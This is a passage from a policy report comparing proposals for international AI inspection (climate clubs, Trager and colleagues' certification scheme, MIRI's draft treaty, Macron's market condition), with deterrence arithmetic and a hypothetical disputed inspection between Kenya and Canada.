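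The economist William Nordhaus modelled a similar arrangement for carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains by joining. Without a tariff, no club lasted if it did much more to cut emissions than its members would have done alone. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 a tonne even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in all of them.

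The penalty therefore has to grow with the burden of membership. For AI, the burden could be much heavier than a carbon price of $25, particularly for a government that expects military or economic dominance from its next model. Nordhaus also acknowledged that his tariff would conflict with existing trade law, so governments would have to amend that law.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) takes its design mainly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines and airports. It cannot ground a plane, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short of the agency's standards.

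Under the proposal, an International AI Organization would certify countries in the same way. A certified country would have to license frontier developers, their models and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest possible thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for models and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

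Governments often fail to punish a violator because each hopes that others will bear the cost. The proposal addresses this by requiring a country to write the trade bans into its own law to get its certificate. The bans would then apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. But if a country with a large market left, others might drop their bans too, and the system could collapse.

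Some evidence supports tying rules to trade. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with international standards against money laundering in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The body overseeing those standards audits countries and lists those with weak controls. These figures measure compliance with the standards and don't show how much less money criminals laundered.

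Bans on chips and on direct access to models would be easier to enforce than bans on all products that AI has helped to make. A customs officer can recognise a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it.

National laws also define general-purpose AI differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty regulate the same four functions, in similar terms. But of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical trigger. The other 15 use a written description or the type of content a model produces. Most of them would have to change their laws before anyone could certify them against a compute threshold.

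Certification would also leave out much of what this report means by inspection. The organisation would audit the American regulator, which would in turn visit OpenAI. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because international inspectors inside the most advanced laboratories would probably spread technical secrets. The organisation would examine companies directly only when their government asked it to, which would mostly help countries that lack a regulator and have little frontier AI to inspect.

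### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies.

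Only members could own or operate the chips the treaty covers. A member that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, the loss of its hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, and could do the same in a country that had never joined. The drafters argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence. Including these powers would also make the treaty far more dangerous if somebody misread the evidence, and a state that never consented to the treaty would have good legal grounds to call such an attack aggression.

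The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

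### Macron's market condition

Emmanuel Macron's proposal is the least developed. He told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles, according to dpa-AFX. He did not say which markets, who would decide whether a company had kept its commitments, or what an excluded company would have to do to regain access.

| | Certification by Trager and colleagues | MIRI draft treaty | Macron's proposal |
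|---|---|---|---|
| Entry duties | License frontier developers, models and large data centres; possibly enforce the trade bans | Ban large training runs, monitor chips, restrict research | Accept the Paris Call's principles |
| Benefits | Trade in AI products and chips; help for states without a regulator | Supervised use of advanced chips | Access to markets |
| Penalties | Loss of certification and the trade that depends on it | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, and force as a last resort | Exclusion from markets, by an undefined procedure |
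| Exit | No set notice period; trade benefits end with certification | 12 months' notice; the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Undefined |

The Paris Call contains no right of entry, so a company could meet Macron's condition without admitting an inspector. But the idea would work just as well with stricter terms. The EU could, for example, let a developer sell its models only if the developer accepted visits from a new international body.

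The United States could offer other countries access to advanced American models, a benefit no other government can match, and make it conditional on inspection, as it did with nuclear technology in the 1950s. In June 2026 G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or companies such access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But they discussed it as a way to strengthen partners' cyber defences, and nobody proposed inspections in return.

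### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a government would gain g by secretly breaking the rules and would lose L if inspectors caught it. If the chance of detection is p, and the government keeps its gain either way, its expected result is g − pL. Cheating fails to pay when:

p > g ÷ L

If cheating brings a gain of 100 and being caught brings a loss of 200, inspectors need a better than 50 per cent chance of catching the cheat to deter cheating. If they have only a 5 per cent chance, the loss must exceed 2,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can reliably estimate the value of a secret lead in AI.

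Other members must also impose the penalty, and they may hesitate. The last column below assumes they impose it only half the time.

| Chance of detection | Loss needed if members always impose it | Loss needed if they impose it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 111 | More than 222 |
| 50% | More than 200 | More than 400 |
| 20% | More than 500 | More than 1,000 |
| 5% | More than 2,000 | More than 4,000 |

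Doubling the reliability of punishment therefore deters as much as doubling its size, which is the best argument for automatic trade bans. A threatened loss of 4,000 may even deter less than one of 400, because trade bans also hurt the governments that impose them, and those governments will look for excuses not to impose a ruinous one. They will also worry about punishing an innocent country.

Repeated inspections help if each gives an independent chance of discovery. The MIRI draft would allow at most twenty inspections in one country in a year. If each had a 5 per cent chance of catching a cheat, all twenty together would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if all twenty teams visit declared data centres and the forbidden work is somewhere else, the chance remains close to zero.

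Deterrence also depends on what a government loses by refusing inspection. A guilty government can let inspectors in and lose L, or keep them out and accept the consequences of refusal. If it would lose 200 by being discovered but only 40 by refusing, it will refuse. Because 40 is less than the 100 it gained, even perfect detection would not deter it. The loss from refusing access must therefore be about as large as the loss from being caught. North Korea and Iran both kept inspectors out of suspect or bombed sites for long periods, and neither lost enough to change its mind.

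A heavy penalty for refusing inspection is fair only if an innocent host can protect its secrets another way. Managed access makes this possible, and members should lift the penalty as soon as inspectors get in.

The formula fails when a government believes it could win everything, because if the expected gain is larger than any loss other countries can inflict, no chance of detection is high enough to deter it. The MIRI draft assumes there is no such gain, because superintelligence built too soon would kill everyone, including the winner. A government that shared that belief would have much less reason to cheat, but its rivals could not be sure that it did share it.

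### What neutrality would require

A country that hosts an organisation has some power over who can attend its meetings. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly had to move its debate from New York to Geneva to hear him. An AI inspectorate would be safer in a country with no frontier developer, under an agreement that obliged the host to admit all staff and delegates. It could keep a second office elsewhere in case the host broke that agreement.

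A country that pays a large share of an organisation's budget can gain control over its staff. In April 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, led a campaign to dismiss the organisation's director general, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while he said he was targeted for trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A treaty could give the director a single fixed term and let an independent panel decide on any dismissal. If it also capped each member's share of the budget at 10 per cent and required a year's reserve, no member could stop inspections by withholding its payment.

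The countries strongest in AI will want influence in return for opening their laboratories. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. A body with reserved seats can still be neutral as long as those seats carry no veto. China has no formal veto in the Shanghai organisation, but it provides the headquarters, and the body can accept gifts from governments and companies.

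Data may be the hardest of these to keep neutral. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian laboratory that admitted its inspectors would in effect open its records to both powers. A neutral body would leave sensitive files on the owner's premises, record everyone who looked at them, and take away only the answers it needed.

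The body would also have to handle intelligence from its members. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider information from national spy agencies, but kept its own means of checking it. The agency limited access to this information to a few employees, had them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. States could also brief the director general privately. An AI inspectorate would need such rules from the start, because a tip from an intelligence service may be the only sign of an undeclared data centre.

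### A disputed inspection from request to penalty

Suppose such a body has 40 members and a council of 15 that includes Kenya and Canada. Thieves have used an AI agent to empty thousands of Kenyan mobile-money accounts, and network records point to a data centre in Canada. The developer says it shut the agent down before the thefts began. The procedure below is hypothetical, but several of its deadlines come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft.

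1. Kenya sends its evidence to the director and to Canada. Canada must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. The developer must immediately preserve its logs and send the inspectorate codes that would reveal any later change.
2. Canada repeats the developer's denial. Kenya is not satisfied and requests an inspection, naming the data centre and the period it wants examined.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as abusive or outside the treaty. That takes 12 of its 15 votes, and neither Kenya nor Canada may vote. Only five members want to stop it, so it goes ahead.
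4. Canada gets 24 hours' notice. The team includes no Kenyans, Canadians or former employees of the developer's competitors. Canada could have removed names from the list of inspectors when the body drew it up, but it cannot do so now.
5. On site, inspectors compare the logs with the codes and search for the agent's activity after the supposed shutdown. They interview the engineers on duty without managers in the room. The developer hides its customers' names and its training methods.
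6. The developer refuses to open one group of servers because, it says, they do work for the defence ministry. Canada has 48 hours to answer the question in another way, for example by letting a smaller team search those servers only for the agent's identifier. Canada offers nothing.
7. The inspectors send a draft report to both governments, which have five days to comment. The possible findings are a breach, no evidence of a breach, and no conclusion because the host denied access. They choose the last of these and publish a summary.
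8. Canada has 14 days to admit the team to the remaining servers. If it still refuses, other members must suspend chip sales to Canada and stop buying the developer's services. A vote of three-quarters of the council could delay this but nobody has to vote to start it. Canada can appeal to three independent arbitrators, and the suspension ends when inspectors have finished their work.

If Canada gave in on the tenth day and inspectors found that the agent had kept running, Kenya would have evidence for a claim for damages. If they found nothing, their report would protect the developer from a false accusation. Kenya would pay the costs only if the arbitrators decided it had acted in bad faith, because a country that feared having to pay would hesitate to report a real problem.

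Canada's military excuse shows that a treaty would need exact wording on military use. If the treaty excluded every server with a military customer, a developer could exempt all its racks by putting a military customer on each one. But few governments with an army would sign a treaty without any military exclusion. The search in step 6 is a compromise, and it would fail if the developer had changed the agent's identifier.

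### If the United States or China stays out

Canada is an easier example than the United States or China, which could keep inspectors out by not joining. The MIRI researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. A body that included neither country could not stop the race between them.

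The body could still make foreign developers accept some inspection as a condition of selling in member countries. A company's licence would require it to give inspectors access to specified records and test versions of its models, wherever it kept them. The company's home government might forbid this, as the United States did when it stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models to foreigners. Members would then have to use the model uninspected or give it up.

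A small club probably could not sustain that choice. Six states signed the Paris Call at its launch. Three of them (Finland, France and the Netherlands) belong to the EU, which controls its members' trade policy, so they cannot impose trade bans on their own. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, notes that the list of participants for that meeting included no official EU representatives. If the rest of the EU joined, the club would gain about 360 million consumers, and even the largest developers would find it hard to ignore.

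The club would also include ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. In principle, the Netherlands could block their sale to factories that supplied uninspected laboratories. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and the US government has already used export rules to influence where the company may sell. Europe also needs the chips those factories make.

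Members would have to withstand pressure from both the United States and China. Ursula von der Leyen said in December 2026 that the two countries had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). At the same event, eight European companies, including ASML and Mistral AI, promised to work on projects such as new computing capacity and chip design. Those projects could eventually make a boycott less damaging to Europe. In the meantime, Washington could divide the club by offering trusted-partner access to governments that left it.

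This objection is strong against a club that tries to force the two powers to join, but weaker against one that starts by inspecting its own members and shows that the method works. Trager and colleagues recommend starting with a small group alongside talks on a global system, partly because an alternative may make reluctant states more willing to bargain.

### Strict terms and wide membership

Strict conditions would deter some countries from joining, as higher carbon prices did in Nordhaus's model. But most countries have no frontier developer and few large data centres, so accepting inspectors would be a small burden. The greater burden would be hiring regulators and giving up cheap uninspected models. The body could do the regulators' technical work, as Trager and colleagues propose, and pay for it from a fund like the Montreal Protocol's.

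Poorer members could have more time to write laws and train staff, but the body should not relax inspectors' right of entry. Otherwise a developer could move its riskiest work to whichever member had the longest grace period. Shipowners have long done something similar by registering vessels in countries with lax rules.

If negotiators had to choose, a dozen members that gave inspectors real access would be more useful at first than a hundred that did not. The small group would at least learn whether inspectors could find anything useful. But it would also write the rules, and countries that joined later could fairly complain that they had no say. A conference after three years, with a guaranteed vote for new members on the technical standards, would partly address that complaint.

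### Leaks, capture and withdrawal

Trager and colleagues warn of leaks, and say that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They give the example of a new algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient. An international official who learned of it could give a rival a large advantage by passing on a single sentence, and securing the model's weights would not prevent that.

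Their solution is to leave routine visits to national regulators. A treaty could also give international inspectors the right to enter when members dispute a regulator's findings, and to join a few visits at random. Fewer foreigners would then see inside a laboratory, but international inspectors would still come if the national regulator covered something up. Inspectors investigating an incident could usually work from logs and interviews without learning how the company trained its model. Some risk would remain, and the most secretive states might reject the treaty because of it.

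Other critics fear that the largest companies would capture the inspectorate, since they employ most of the experts and could write technical standards that only they can afford to meet. Barring inspectors from working for developers for some years after they leave would help, though it would make recruitment harder. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives business, environmental and social groups equal voting power in its assembly. An AI body could give such groups a role in setting standards while leaving decisions on inspections to governments.

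A treaty could also entrench the advantage of countries already ahead, as the NPT did for its five nuclear-weapon states. This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, under which existing models could stay in use but nobody could train a larger one. A country without a strong model would have to depend on those that had one. Rules that apply equally to every laboratory above a threshold are easier to defend, especially if members get affordable access to inspected models. Such rules would still favour the leaders if the main one were a limit on further progress.

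Members could also withdraw. The NPT requires only three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. With similar terms, a government could leave soon after inspectors became suspicious. A year's notice, with full inspection rights until the last day, would give other members more time to respond. The treaty could also state that leaving does not cancel an inspection already under way or a penalty already due.

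The MIRI draft would require a departing state to move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or permanently disable them. It cites North Korea as evidence that ordinary penalties may not stop a determined state from leaving, and mentions stronger measures such as switches that let each side turn off the other's chips. A spy or hacker who gained control of such a switch could shut down a country's data centres, and few governments would accept that risk.

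Milder arrangements might still discourage members from leaving. If members bought chips on licences that they had to renew every year, a state that left would keep its hardware but lose the right to replacements and software updates. Its chips would still work for some time, so other members would have months or years to respond, but they could not be certain of stopping the state.
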